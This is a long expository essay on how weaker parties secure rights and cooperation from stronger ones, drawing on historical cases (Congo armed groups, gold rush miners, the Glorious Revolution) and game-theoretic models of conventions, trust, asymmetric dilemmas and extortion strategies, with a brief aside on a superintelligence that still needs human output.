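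Armed groups in eastern Congo have behaved much as this theory predicts. Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, studied how they responded when local minerals became more valuable. Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is bulky and hard to hide. When demand rose, armed groups settled at the mines, charged customs duties and provided protection. VoxEU's *On the origins of the state*, a summary of the research, adds that this happened mostly near airports, where traders flew coltan to the world market. Gold is easy to conceal, so when it became more valuable, armed groups settled instead in the villages where miners spent their earnings. People were better off where a militia or an army unit had settled in this way.

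In *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2024) studied rebels in the same region who lost this stake when a government military operation stopped them from collecting taxes but did not disarm them. The rebels began plundering the people they had been taxing. Where the government negotiated with rebels instead, the researchers found no such rise in plunder, but the talks damaged the state's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form.

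### Leaving

Subjects can get better terms from a selfish ruler if they can leave. In the table, cutting the tax rate from 50 to 40 per cent costs the ruler only 1 and leaves his subjects 11 better off. A ruler who already takes as much as he can therefore loses very little by making a moderate concession, and even a small risk that people will move away may persuade him to make one.

Medieval merchants put pressure on the rulers of trading towns by taking their trade elsewhere. In 1280 German merchants with grievances against Bruges moved their business to nearby Aardenburg, and returned two years later on better terms. A town that cheats one merchant loses only that merchant's trade, which may matter little to it. Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast argued in 1994 that merchants needed guilds to make a boycott effective. The guilds organised boycotts and punished members who broke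 them, since a merchant could profit by trading while competitors stayed away.

The stronger party can respond by stopping the weaker one from leaving. The Black Death made labour scarce across much of Europe in the fourteenth century. English lords tried to hold down wages and restrict movement by law, but peasants could often find another lord who wanted workers, and serfdom faded. Labour was also scarce in much of eastern Europe, but over the following centuries lords there tied peasants to the land, and states helped return runaways. Over 2.5 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, when its government built the Berlin Wall to stop others from leaving.

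Exit also works only if the weak are more mobile than the strong. Leeson (2007) points out in *Trading with Bandits* that villagers cannot protect themselves by boycotting an armed caravan, because it can still come back and rob them.

### Getting paid first

Leeson studied how villagers dealt with trading caravans in west central Africa in the later nineteenth century, when no government had authority over both sides. The caravans bought ivory, rubber and beeswax for European exporters on the Angolan coast. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people, and because the traders controlled the supply of guns to the interior, they were often stronger than the villages they visited.

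Suppose a caravan can get 10 by plundering a well-stocked village, 6 by trading with it, 3 by staying at home and 1 by plundering one with little in store. If the villagers build up stocks to sell, the caravan steals them. If they produce only what they need, the caravan stays at home. That keeps the villagers safe, but both sides lose the gains from trade.

The villagers' solution was to keep their stocks low and sell on credit. Traders paid in advance, often in cloth, tobacco or alcohol, which villagers used up before anyone could take it back. The villagers then gathered the rubber or hunted the elephants. The caravan had to wait for goods worth 6, so trade beat staying at home as long as the caravan's discount factor was above 3/6, or one half. Villagers had reason to deliver because traders took what they could from those who defaulted. One trader seized ten men and ten goats from a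 chief who could not repay. A trader who had paid in advance also had reason to protect the village, since he would lose if someone else raided it.

Villages whose wealth was livestock or slaves could not protect it as well, because they could not leave it uncollected in the forest. If plundering such a village was worth 4, a trader needed a discount factor above two thirds to prefer trade, and less patient traders would rob it. These villages charged visiting traders tribute before letting them trade, and Leeson thinks the patient traders' payments helped cover the losses from raids by the others.

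The evidence is patchy because it comes from the reports of about 20 European travellers, but the timing fits this explanation. Travellers rarely mentioned such credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were a major export and withholding future goods could not protect people from traders who wanted to seize them. Credit became common after Portugal banned the slave trade in Angola in 1836 and ivory, rubber and wax grew in importance.

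The arrangement also depended on the traders being unable or unwilling to force people to work. Farther north, in the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled from 1885 to 1908, agents held women hostage until their husbands brought in a quota of rubber. As in Leeson's cases, the rubber was still in the forest, but the agents could stay and punish anyone who failed to collect it.

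### Resisting together

Subjects who cannot leave or withhold their output may still be able to remove a ruler if enough of them act at once. Olson explained that they seldom do because each person who joins a revolt bears the full risk of joining but gets only a tiny share of the benefit. This helps rulers survive even when nearly everyone would be better off without them.

Weingast argued in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) that rulers also survive by dividing their subjects. Suppose there are two groups, and the ruler needs the support of at least one. Each year he can take 3 from either group. A group loses 1 by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist. The group he leaves alone would lose 1 defending someone else's property, so it stays out, and the victim gives in.

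If the ruler is equally likely to pick either group, each loses an average of 1.5 a year. Helping the other group costs 1 now but preserves an understanding that will save 1.5 in every later year, so it is worthwhile for any group with a discount factor of at least 0.4. If the ruler shares 1 of his takings with the group he spares, the threshold rises to two thirds. If he always robs the same group, the other has no selfish reason to help, however patient it is, so this mechanism doesn't protect a minority that the ruler can safely single out.

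The groups also have to agree on what counts as an abuse, because each needs to know when the other will resist. Weingast thought a main use of a written constitution was to give people a shared list of acts to resist, though it cannot force a ruler to do anything. His leading example is England, where the Tory party stood by in the early 1680s while Charles II drove its Whig rivals out of local power. James II then turned on the Tories as well, and in 1688 the two parties combined against him. The 1689 Bill of Rights listed the royal abuses that neither party would accept.

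Rulers who understand the danger of their subjects coordinating try to prevent it. In 2013 Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that Chinese censors left much criticism of the government online but removed posts that might lead people to act together.

### Handing over power

The English crown after 1688 is the best-known example of a ruler whose promises became more believable once it had lost the power to break them. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that the Stuart kings had trouble borrowing because lenders could not make them repay. In 1672, for instance, Charles II stopped payment on much of his debt. After 1688 the crown could not raise taxes or suspend laws without Parliament, where many of its creditors had allies, and the Act of Settlement of 1701 ended the king's right to dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose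 from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and interest rates on it fell over the next few decades. On this account, the limits on the crown made it richer and helped it win wars.

Later research has weakened several parts of this argument. Gregory Clark reported in 1996 that returns on land and other private investments barely changed after 1688, which suggests that private property had already been fairly safe for generations. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that interest on government debt stayed high and unstable for about four decades after the revolution, rising and falling mainly with wars. David Stasavage found that lenders were more confident when the Whigs, who had closer ties to them, were in power. The crown did borrow far more than before, and Parliament's control of taxes probably helped, but the new institutions reassured lenders only when people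 in power wanted to repay them.

Olson attributed the English settlement to a balance of power. After decades of conflict, no group was strong enough to dominate the others, and each wanted insurance against its rivals. A Parliament that included them all, with independent judges, was the best any of them could get. If he was right, the promises were believable because power was already divided. But they protected only the groups that shared that power. In Ireland, a Protestant parliament soon barred Catholics from buying land.

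Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson gave a similar explanation of voting rights in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). When the poor can threaten revolution during a crisis, the rich can promise to share their wealth, but they will have no reason to do so once the crisis passes and the threat fades. Powell identifies this mechanism as the one behind preventive war.

If the poor take the place of the declining state in the preventive war example, a revolution this year is worth 1.3 to them. Without the vote, the rich can credibly offer them at most 1.2. If the vote gives the poor enough power to secure 0.4 next year, peace is worth 1.4 to them, and they have no reason to revolt. The rich also gain by giving up power, because they keep 0.6 instead of the 0.5 they would expect from a revolution.

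Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found some support for this in 2014. Between 1820 and 1938, European countries were more likely to widen the vote after revolutionary unrest in neighbouring countries. Fear was not the only reason. In 2004 Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued that many wealthy Britons wanted a larger electorate because politicians with few voters to please spent money on favours instead of public works such as sewers.

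A stronger party can easily take back power that the weak hold only on paper. Black men in the American South gained the vote after the Civil War, under the protection of federal troops. After the troops left, white Southerners used violence, and later new state constitutions, to stop black men from voting. In Louisiana the number of registered black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. White landowners needed black workers throughout this period, but this did not preserve the workers' political rights.

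### When the need ends

A ruler's stake in taxes, the threat of leaving and payment in advance all depend on the stronger party wanting what the weaker one produces. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies these three restraints to a superintelligence, so its argument is limited to one that still has a use for human output. Without such a use, the stronger party can even want the weaker one to leave. Some Highland landlords who wanted land for sheep paid for their tenants' passage to Canada.

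Governments with oil partly test what happens when rulers need their subjects less, since they can pay their soldiers without taxing many people. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that depended heavily on oil exports were less democratic than others, even after he allowed for income and several other differences. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil did not make them less democratic. Oil-rich rulers still need soldiers and officials, so neither study shows what would happen if a ruler needed nobody.

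Joint resistance can protect people even after a ruler stops needing what they produce, because it makes them hard to rule. But much of that difficulty comes from the ruler's need for other people to enforce orders. In October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the security forces sent to control them did not attack. A government whose forces would obey any order would have had less to fear from the crowd, and resistance to it would protect people only if they could do serious damage themselves.

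A share of political power can last even longer. Retired people in rich democracies no longer supply labour, and many receive more from the state than they pay in, but they vote in large numbers and governments are wary of cutting their pensions. A government that tried to take away their votes would have to overcome the courts, the opposition and millions of younger people who expect to grow old.

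## How do rights come to be respected without an enforcer?

Courts help protect pensioners' votes, but judges and police officers also need a reason to uphold a right. In *A Positive Account of Property Rights* (1994), the economist David Friedman asks who controls the men with guns if they are the ones who keep order. At some level, people must respect each other's rights without anyone above them forcing them to.

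### Property as a convention

In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume thought property began as a convention, a practice that each person follows because the others do, though a different practice could also have worked. One neighbour leaves the other's goods alone as long as the other does the same, and both can see that this suits them. They can do this without promising anything, just as two men can row a boat together. The rule spreads slowly as people learn how much trouble breaking it causes. He thought languages and money had developed in the same way.

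Hume didn't think kindness could replace the convention. A borrower owes money even to an enemy, or to a miser who will never spend it, and even when his own family needs it more. If he acted only from kindness, he might keep the money in each case. Hume concluded that only greed was strong enough to restrain greed, once people saw that they would have more in the long run if they left each other's possessions alone.

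Rowing is an easy case because neither man gains by stopping, but someone who could take a neighbour's harvest would gain by doing so. A model of animal fights shows how a convention might hold despite that incentive.

### Hawks, doves and owners

Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, considered two animals that meet over something both want. Each can escalate, which means fighting until one of them retreats or is hurt, or merely display, and retreat if the other escalates. Biologists call these strategies Hawk and Dove. Suppose the prize is worth 4 and an injury costs 6. Two equally matched animals that both escalate each have an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 6, an average of −1. The payoffs to the animal making the choice are:

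| | Other escalates | Other displays |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate | −1 | 4 |
| Display | 0 | 2 |

If the animals follow no rule about who gives way, the stable rate of escalation is the value of the prize divided by the harm from an injury, or two thirds. At that rate, escalating and displaying both earn 0.67 on average. If animals escalated less often, escalating would earn more than displaying, and the rate would rise again.

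Now suppose that one of the two animals always has the prize already, and that each is the possessor half the time. Both follow the rule of escalating if they are the possessor and displaying if they aren't. Nobody fights, and the average payoff rises to 2. By the formulas on a University of Maryland course slide, an animal among rule-followers averages 1.5 if it always escalates and 1 if it always displays. Neither animal gains by breaking the rule, so the rule is an equilibrium. This works even if possession doesn't make an animal stronger or hungrier. In *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986), Robert Sugden argued that human property could have begun the same way.

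In the model, the opposite rule is just as stable. If newcomers always took the prize and possessors always gave it up, nobody would gain by resisting. But the rule would work badly for farming, since no one would keep a field for long.

The model has so far assumed that the two are equally good at fighting. Suppose instead that the possessor is weaker but will fight, and that a stronger newcomer would win with probability x. The newcomer expects this from a fight:

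4x − 6(1 − x) = 10x − 6

That is more than zero whenever x is above 0.6, so with these payoffs the rule protects a weaker possessor only if the stronger party would lose at least four fights in ten. If the loss from an injury were 60, the rule would protect a possessor who could win one fight in 15. The rule can spare the two sides a fight, but how much inequality it can withstand depends on how much the stronger side could lose by fighting.

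### Butterflies in the sun

The best-known evidence for the possessor rule in nature came from the speckled wood butterfly. In the summer of 1976, Nick Davies noticed males defending patches of sunlight on a woodland floor, where they waited for females. When another male flew in, the two spiralled upwards for a few seconds and the intruder left. Davies netted the owners, let other males settle in the empty patches, and then released the owners. In *Revisiting Davies 1978* (2018), an interview published by Sridhar, he recalled that the newcomer won every time, even if it had been there for only a minute or two and the old owner had held the patch for hours.

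Later studies reached different conclusions. *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023) describes field observations in which owners that had temporarily left their patch usually won it back. *Residency effects in animal contests* (Kemp and Wiklund, 2004) reports experiments on two populations of the butterfly, in which the more aggressive males tended to become residents and each win helped them win again. Leimar and McNamara think that, across species, owners usually win because they fight better or value the place more. Davies told Sridhar that he had been too quick to see an arbitrary rule, but he still thinks his intruders gave up so easily because a patch wasn't worth a serious fight when another would soon be free.

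Apparent respect for ownership can be respect for the owner's strength, or a lack of interest in the property. Among people, too, a powerful landowner may leave his poor neighbour's field alone because he recognises the neighbour's right to it, or just because he doesn't want it.

### Lines that both sides can see

People can follow a rule about property only if they agree on where one person's property ends. The economist Thomas Schelling noticed that people can often reach such agreements without talking. In one of his puzzles, two strangers have to choose where and when to meet in New York without communicating. Friedman writes in *A Positive Account of Rights* that he had heard that students who tried it met at noon under the clock at Grand Central Station. Economists call this kind of solution a focal point, or Schelling point, because it stands out to both people and each expects the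 other to notice it.

Friedman thinks rights work like the border between two farmers who have no law over them. Each would like more land, and neither can believe what the other says about the least he would accept. A stream between their farms stands out as a border, so they may well settle on it.

One farmer might then ask for a small tribute, say 1 a year. Suppose fighting would cost the other farmer 5 but settle the matter for good. Paying once is cheaper than fighting. But if he pays this year, there is no obvious reason for the demands to stop, and with a discount factor of 0.9, paying 1 every year costs him 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Fighting is then better, and a neighbour who understands this may never ask. Friedman gives a similar explanation for Britain's decision to send a fleet to recover the Falkland Islands in 1982. Bringing all the islanders to England and supporting them for life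 would have been much cheaper. However, other governments could recognise a policy of defending all British territory, and an exception for the Falklands would have led them to look for more exceptions.

Laws can create new boundaries that people will defend. Friedman suggests that if a court gives landowners rights over water but not air, they will fight a factory that pollutes their stream but put up with its smoke. Any plan to give legal rights to new holders, such as AI systems, relies partly on this effect.

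The stream is less help when the two sides are very unequal. Friedman assumed that his farmers were about equally able to attack and to defend themselves. He compares people who stand up for their rights to territorial animals, which fight harder the further an intruder comes in, so that the intruder usually retreats unless it is much stronger. Both sides also have to recognise the same boundaries, so Friedman expects more violence where cultures meet. British settlers in Australia treated land as unowned if nobody had fenced or farmed it, although Aboriginal peoples had boundaries that their neighbours knew well. The settlers had guns and imposed their own idea of a boundary.

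### Ranchers and miners

Ellickson (1986), in *Of Coase and Cattle*, studied how neighbours in Shasta County, California, dealt with stray cattle. By law, a rancher was liable for any damage his cattle did on "closed range", but usually not on "open range". Ellickson found that this distinction made very little difference. Nobody he met, including lawyers and insurance adjusters, fully knew the trespass rules. Nearly everyone followed the same norms on both kinds of range: owners should keep their animals off other people's land, and neighbours should put up with a little damage. Ranchers who found a stray in their herd often fed it for weeks or months, at a cost of perhaps $10 to $100, and almost never asked for the money.

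Neighbours there also had to deal with each other about water, fences and the volunteer fire department, and expected to keep doing so for years. They kept rough mental accounts of who owed whom. When cattle owned by a man Ellickson calls Frank Ellis ate several tons of a neighbour's hay, worth $300 to $500, Ellis offered to replace it. The neighbour refused, partly because he had left the hay unfenced and partly because he preferred to have Ellis in his debt.

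Most residents could expect their own animals to stray sometimes. When the trespassing was one-sided, the norms allowed the victim to act once the imbalance grew too large. People gossiped about persistent offenders and, in serious cases, harmed the offenders' animals. Even a smallholder could do this to a big rancher, so the norms still relied partly on retaliation. These measures weren't always enough. Ellis deliberately grazed cattle on other people's land, and some of his neighbours petitioned the county, unsuccessfully, to close the range.

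California had almost no law during the gold rush. The United States had just taken the territory from Mexico, and its military governor had abolished the Mexican mining laws without replacing them. Soldiers earned $7 a month, and many deserted to look for gold. Umbeck (1977) writes in *The California Gold Rush* that every miner on public land was legally a trespasser until 1866. The miners held meetings and made their own rules about how much ground a man could claim and what he had to do to keep it.

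In *Might Makes Rights* (1981), Umbeck argued that force had shaped these agreements even though miners seldom used it. No miner would accept much less than he could take by fighting. Most miners had guns, which made a small man about as dangerous as a large one. The agreements therefore gave each man a claim of roughly equal value, with smaller plots where the ground was richer. Umbeck's reasoning resembles Hobbes's argument that people make peace on equal terms because anyone can kill anyone else.

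Gold rush miners' claims were not very secure. In *Gold Rushes Are All the Same*, McDowell (2012) reports that the earliest claims gave a miner little more than the right to use the ground, and that claim jumpers, who took over other people's claims, also had to follow strict rules. Clay and Wright, in *Gold Rush Legacy*, find that jumping became the most common way to get a claim, because the rules often favoured whoever would put the ground to use sooner. In *Order Without Law*, they add that the mining codes paid as much attention to the rights of jumpers as to those of holders, which led to constant insecurity and lawsuits. Still, McDowell reports that the miners were remarkably law-abiding by all accounts, so an agreed procedure seems to have kept the peace even though it didn't make ownership secure.

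The miners' equality did not extend to everyone. In 1850 California began charging foreign miners $20 a month to dig, and those who didn't pay could lose their place. Native peoples, who already lived on the land, fared far worse. The historian Benjamin Madley estimates that California's native population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 by 1870, through disease, hunger and killings by settlers, militias and soldiers.

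### How a convention comes to favour one group

The philosophers Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor have modelled how unfair conventions can develop between groups. In a simple version, two people divide 10 units, and each demands 4, 5 or 6. If the demands total 10 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise each gets a disagreement payoff, which may be nothing. The population has two groups, and people can tell who belongs to which, so they can treat insiders and outsiders differently. Over time they copy whatever has worked best for others in their own group.

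Dealings between two groups can settle into three stable patterns. Both groups may demand 5, or either one may demand 6 while the other demands 4. The unequal patterns last because a person who faces a demand for 6 can get 4 by asking for 4, but loses it by asking for more.

Suppose that everyone starts out undecided, so that each group makes the three demands equally often. A person's average payoff then depends on what he gets when bargaining fails:

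| Disagreement payoff | Demand 4 | Demand 5 | Demand 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.3 | 4 |

A group with nothing to fall back on learns to demand 4, because the other side never refuses it. A group that gets 3 when bargaining fails risks less by demanding more, and at first it does best by demanding 5. Suppose that later 80 per cent of the weaker group demand 4 and the rest divide evenly between 5 and 6. The stronger group now gets 5.4 on average by demanding 6 and 4.8 by demanding 5, so it moves up to 6, and the weaker group is stuck with 4. Nash's solution also gives a larger share to the party with the better disagreement point, but there the two parties work out a deal. Here the stronger group gets more without anyone having to make a threat or even know that the other group has more to fall back on.

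The speed at which a group learns can have the same effect. Suppose now that a failed bargain leaves everyone with nothing, but that one group makes up only a tenth of the population. If people meet at random, members of the minority deal with the majority in nine meetings out of ten, while members of the majority deal with the minority in only one. The minority therefore learns much faster how to deal with the other group, and soon settles on the safe demand of 4. Once 80 per cent of the minority do this, a member of the majority averages 4.8 by demanding 6, 4.5 by demanding 5 and 4 by demanding 4. The majority therefore learns to demand 6, an advantage it gains only because it learns more slowly.

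O'Connor calls this the cultural Red King effect, after a biological model in which the slower-evolving of two partner species can end up with the better terms. The faster group benefits instead if the starting mix of demands rewards boldness, because it learns more quickly to ask for more. In 2021 Aydin Mohseni, O'Connor and Hannah Rubin reported an experiment in which 112 people played a bargaining game in 14 separate sessions, and members of the minority did end up with less. Fourteen sessions is a small number, and real minorities can organise, unlike the players in these models.

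In *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of his 1975 book *The Limits of Liberty*, the economist James Buchanan asked whether property rights could emerge from self-interest without assuming that people began as equals. He thought they could, but that their terms would reflect what each side could get by fighting. At the extreme, he allowed for something like a contract of slavery, in which the weak work for the strong and keep slightly more than they need to survive. Both sides might prefer this to fighting and keep to it for generations.

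### When the holder cannot retaliate

A stronger party may respect a right because it fears retaliation, benefits from the rule and doesn't want to undermine it, or cares about the person who holds the right. These motives look alike from the outside until that person can no longer retaliate.

Fear of retaliation can protect people who are too weak to retaliate themselves, if others will do it for them. Medieval Iceland had courts but no police, and a killer who refused to pay compensation risked retaliation from the victim's family. A victim too weak to pursue a claim could also legally transfer it to someone stronger, who could profit from enforcing it. This incentive worked because the law already recognized the victim as someone with a claim.

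Concern for the rule may be a more dependable reason for the strong to respect the rights of the weak, but only if the strong think the rule covers the weak. Strong parties need order among themselves, and if one lord seizes a peasant's field, the other lords may wonder whose land he will take next. Suppose a lord would gain 4 from the field, while the general security of property is worth 50 to him. He will leave the field alone if taking it would raise the chance of losing that security by more than 8 percentage points. He has a lot to lose if the other lords think he has broken the rule that protects them, but almost nothing if they think the rule never applied to peasants.

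Focal points give the peasant some hope of protection. A rule that nobody may take anyone's property is easier to state than one that protects only people above a certain level of strength, because strength varies by degrees and changes over time. A lord who might one day be old or short of allies also has a reason to want the broader rule.

But race, nationality, religion and sex also provide lines that everyone can see, and strong groups have often used them to decide whose rights to respect. California's miners kept rules for each other while settlers and militias were driving native people off the land. At a conference in Berlin in 1884 and 1885, fourteen governments agreed on how to claim territory on the African coast without fighting one another. No African ruler took part, and the European powers went on to divide most of the continent. *A Positive Account of Property Rights* describes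 a similar case among nineteenth-century whaling captains, who had norms for deciding who owned a whale that one ship harpooned and another brought in. They had no norms to limit the catch, and they hunted one species after another nearly to extinction.

Order among the strong sometimes requires them to deny the weak any rights at all. Slave owners respected each other's property, which included people. When the British Parliament voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire, it gave the owners £20 million in compensation and the people they had enslaved nothing.

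The strong sometimes defend a weak rights-holder to preserve the rule itself. Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) found that the conquest of whole states became very rare after 1945, although many states are too weak to defend themselves. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a large coalition drove it out. Kuwait's oil may also have motivated the coalition, but Kuwait was a recognised state and a member of the United Nations, and other governments were concerned about the security of their own borders. By contrast, East Timor had declared independence only nine days before Indonesia invaded in 1975, and few governments had recognised it. Indonesia stayed for 24 years. The strong are likely to protect the weak for the sake of their own order when the rule already covers both and excluding the weak would make some of the strong feel less safe.

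People can also respect rights because they care about the holder, even when none of these other reasons applies. Hume thought such regard too uneven to be the basis of property, but it can be strong enough to make people accept large costs. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that suppressing the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of its national income a year for 60 years. The Africans it protected had no votes in Britain and could not have forced it to act. Kaufmann and Pape give much of the credit to Protestant Dissenters, who thought slavery a sin and whose support British governments needed to stay in power.

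## When can unequal parties trust each other?

A weaker party that depends on a stronger one's goodwill has to decide how far to count on it. To trust someone is to leave them free to harm something you value because you expect that they won't. A passenger who falls asleep on a train trusts strangers not to steal their wallet, and a patient trusts a surgeon with their life. Because of that risk, people need grounds for trust, and philosophers disagree about what those grounds should be.

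### Shared interest or goodwill

The political theorist Russell Hardin argued in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that I trust you when I think you have reasons of your own to look after my interests, usually because you want our dealings to continue. He called this encapsulated interest, because your interest includes mine. His example is Trifonov, a merchant in *The Brothers Karamazov* who is reliable only as long as he expects another loan. A lieutenant colonel keeps lending him army money, which he trades with at a fair and returns with a present. When the army replaces the colonel and he asks for the last loan back, Trifonov denies ever having received any money. The colonel can't complain to anybody because the lending was illegal.

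Hardin, Karen Cook and Margaret Levi argued in *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005) that, on this account, the weak can rarely trust the strong. A landlord who can fill a flat within a week loses little if a tenant leaves, so the tenant has little reason to think that his interests include hers. She may still rent from him, but she is relying on the lease and the courts.

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier started from unequal relationships instead. She complained that moral philosophers had written a great deal about contracts and hardly anything about trust. Contracts suit adults who can sue or walk away, but a baby trusts its parents without being able to do either. Pawar explains that Baier wanted a moral theory that could guide people in relationships where power is unequal, such as those with children, animals and the terminally ill.

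Baier described trust, as a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". In *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (Baier, 1997), she added that "accepted" didn't imply a voluntary decision, since people often trust without thinking about it. She also distinguished trust from mere reliance. Customers may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits to keep poisoned food off the shelves. They trust him if they also count on him not to want them hurt. Kant's neighbours, who told the time by his regular habits, might have been disappointed if he had overslept, but he would not have betrayed them. By this standard, much of what Hardin called trust is only reliance on a motive.

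Baier thought that trust could be bad, since exploitation and conspiracy also thrive on it. Her test was whether the trust would survive if each party knew what the other was relying on to keep them faithful. Suppose a husband relies on his wife's having no money of her own. If she found out, she would have a reason to start saving. Similarly, an employer who learned that an employee was counting on him never to check the accounts would have a reason to check them. Trust based on affection or professional pride usually passes the test, because people who learn that others count on these qualities tend to live up to them.

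Hardin's account is the better guide to whether a stronger party will keep its commitments, because it is based on what that party stands to lose. Baier's test helps to judge whether the relationship is decent, and to identify arrangements that are likely to collapse when someone discovers what sustains them.

### The stronger party's patience

The repeated prisoner's dilemma makes Hardin's idea more exact. In *Fairness over Equality* (2026), a dilemma counts as asymmetric if any of the payoffs differs between the players. The threshold for cooperation, (T − R)/(T − P), can then be much higher for one player than for the other:

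| | Cheats a cooperator (T) | Both cooperate (R) | Both defect (P) | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker party | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Stronger party | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 |

The stronger party gains 4 by cheating once and then loses only 1 in each later round, because it does nearly as well without cooperation. The weaker party gains 2 by cheating and loses 2 in each later round. If both have a discount factor of 0.7, the weaker party would keep its word and the stronger one would not. The weaker party can work this out, so it won't cooperate either, even though the stronger party has no reason to doubt its honesty.

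The weaker party can make cooperation possible by giving the stronger party some of its points. If it gives two thirds of a point after every round in which both cooperate, mutual cooperation is worth 5.67 to the stronger party and 2.33 to the weaker one. Both then need a discount factor of only 0.67, so they can now cooperate at 0.7. The weaker party gets less from each round of cooperation than it would without the transfer, but they could not have cooperated on those better terms.

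Smaller and more frequent dealings also help. Suppose the stronger party's discount factor for a full year is 0.64, and it would cheat on a yearly deal. Splitting the same business into half-yearly deals raises its discount factor from one deal to the next to 0.8, which is just enough to keep it from cheating. Neither remedy works for long if the stronger party keeps gaining strength, because it eventually gains as much from open conflict as from cooperation.

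### When inequality helps cooperation

Inequality doesn't always make cooperation harder. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, studied groups whose members receive an income each round and decide how much of it to put into a common fund. The fund multiplies each contribution by the contributor's productivity, r, and divides the total equally among all n members, so a contributor gets back r/n of each unit. The researchers assumed that r is more than 1 but less than n, which means that contributing increases the group's total but leaves the contributor with less than keeping the money would.

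If the game continues with probability δ after each round, everyone can contribute everything in equilibrium only if, for each member,

δ × (what the member receives from the others' contributions) ≥ e(1 − r/n)

The right-hand side is what the member would gain by keeping its income this round. In a pair, each player's threshold is therefore e(2 − r) divided by the partner's income times the partner's productivity. Hauser and colleagues tested five cases, for which the formula gives these thresholds:

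| Case | Player A: income, productivity | Player B: income, productivity | A needs δ of at least | B needs δ of at least | Largest joint gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50, 1.6 | 50, 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 60 |
| Unequal incomes | 75, 1.6 | 25, 1.6 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 60 |
| Unequal productivity | 50, 1.9 | 50, 1.3 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 60 |
| Richer player more productive | 75, 1.9 | 25, 1.3 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 75 |
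| Richer player less productive | 25, 1.9 | 75, 1.3 | 0.03 | 1.11 | 45 |

When productivity differs and incomes are equal, the less productive player is more tempted to cheat because they lose more by contributing. Shifting income to the more productive player leaves the other with less income to withhold and more to lose if cooperation ends. For productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, cooperation is easiest when the more productive player has about 69 per cent of the income, which lowers the threshold to 0.17.

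If the chance of another round would have to be above 1, full cooperation can't be sustained. When the richer player is the less productive one, that player gets 72.5 a round if both contribute everything, but 75 if neither contributes anything. The poorer player can't contribute enough to make full cooperation worthwhile for the richer one. Too much inequality also rules out full cooperation between equally productive players. If both have a productivity of 1.6, no chance of another round is high enough once one player has more than 80 per cent of the income.

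Hauser and colleagues then ran the five cases as an online experiment with 436 participants, and 203 pairs finished. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, and each player knew both incomes and both productivities. As the theory predicted, pairs in which the richer player was more productive gained the most, and cooperation quickly broke down where the richer player was less productive. The players also seem to have had different ideas of what they owed. Most richer players who were more productive gave the same fraction of their income as their partners, even though this meant giving three times as many tokens. Where the richer player was less productive, that player often matched only the number of tokens the partner gave.

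This confusion about norms is a general problem for unequal partners, because "do as I do" can mean several things. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) distinguishes equal payoffs from fair ones, which allow for differences in how much each side can give and how much it loses by giving. Suppose a weaker party can give up 1 point to give the stronger one 2, and the stronger party can give up 1 to give the weaker one 4. If both always help, the weaker party gains 3 points a round and the stronger one gains 1. If the stronger party helps only 60 per cent of the time, each gains an average of 1.4, but their total falls from 4 to 2.8. If they disagree about which arrangement is right, either side could sincerely accuse the other of not doing its part.

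The effect of inequality also depends on how contributions turn into benefits. In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (January 2026), Wang, Hilbe and Zhang reported games and experiments in which inequality could raise a group's total payoff when each extra contribution added the same amount, but lowered it when contributions had to reach a threshold before they did any good.

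In the experiment by Hauser and colleagues, players could withhold tokens but could not take their partner's, so the results cover inequality in wealth and skill rather than force. *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) came closer to testing force by pairing strong and weak players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with punishment. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. If the partner also punished them, this brought no further benefit, and in some circumstances it made them more likely to keep defecting and retaliate.

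### Extortion

A player can also use repeated dealings to take more than an equal share, even if it is no stronger than its partner. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered strategies that do this by cooperating slightly less than they should. One of them, for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, looks only at the last round:

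| What happened in the last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates now |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11 in 13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1 in 2 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7 in 26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Each player gets 1 per round when both defect. Over a long game, the extortioner's average gain above 1 is three times the other player's, whatever the other player does. If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in only 7 rounds out of 11 and averages 3.73, while the partner averages 1.91. The partner would get just 1 by always defecting, so a partner who cares only about money and thinks the extortioner will never change does best to give in.

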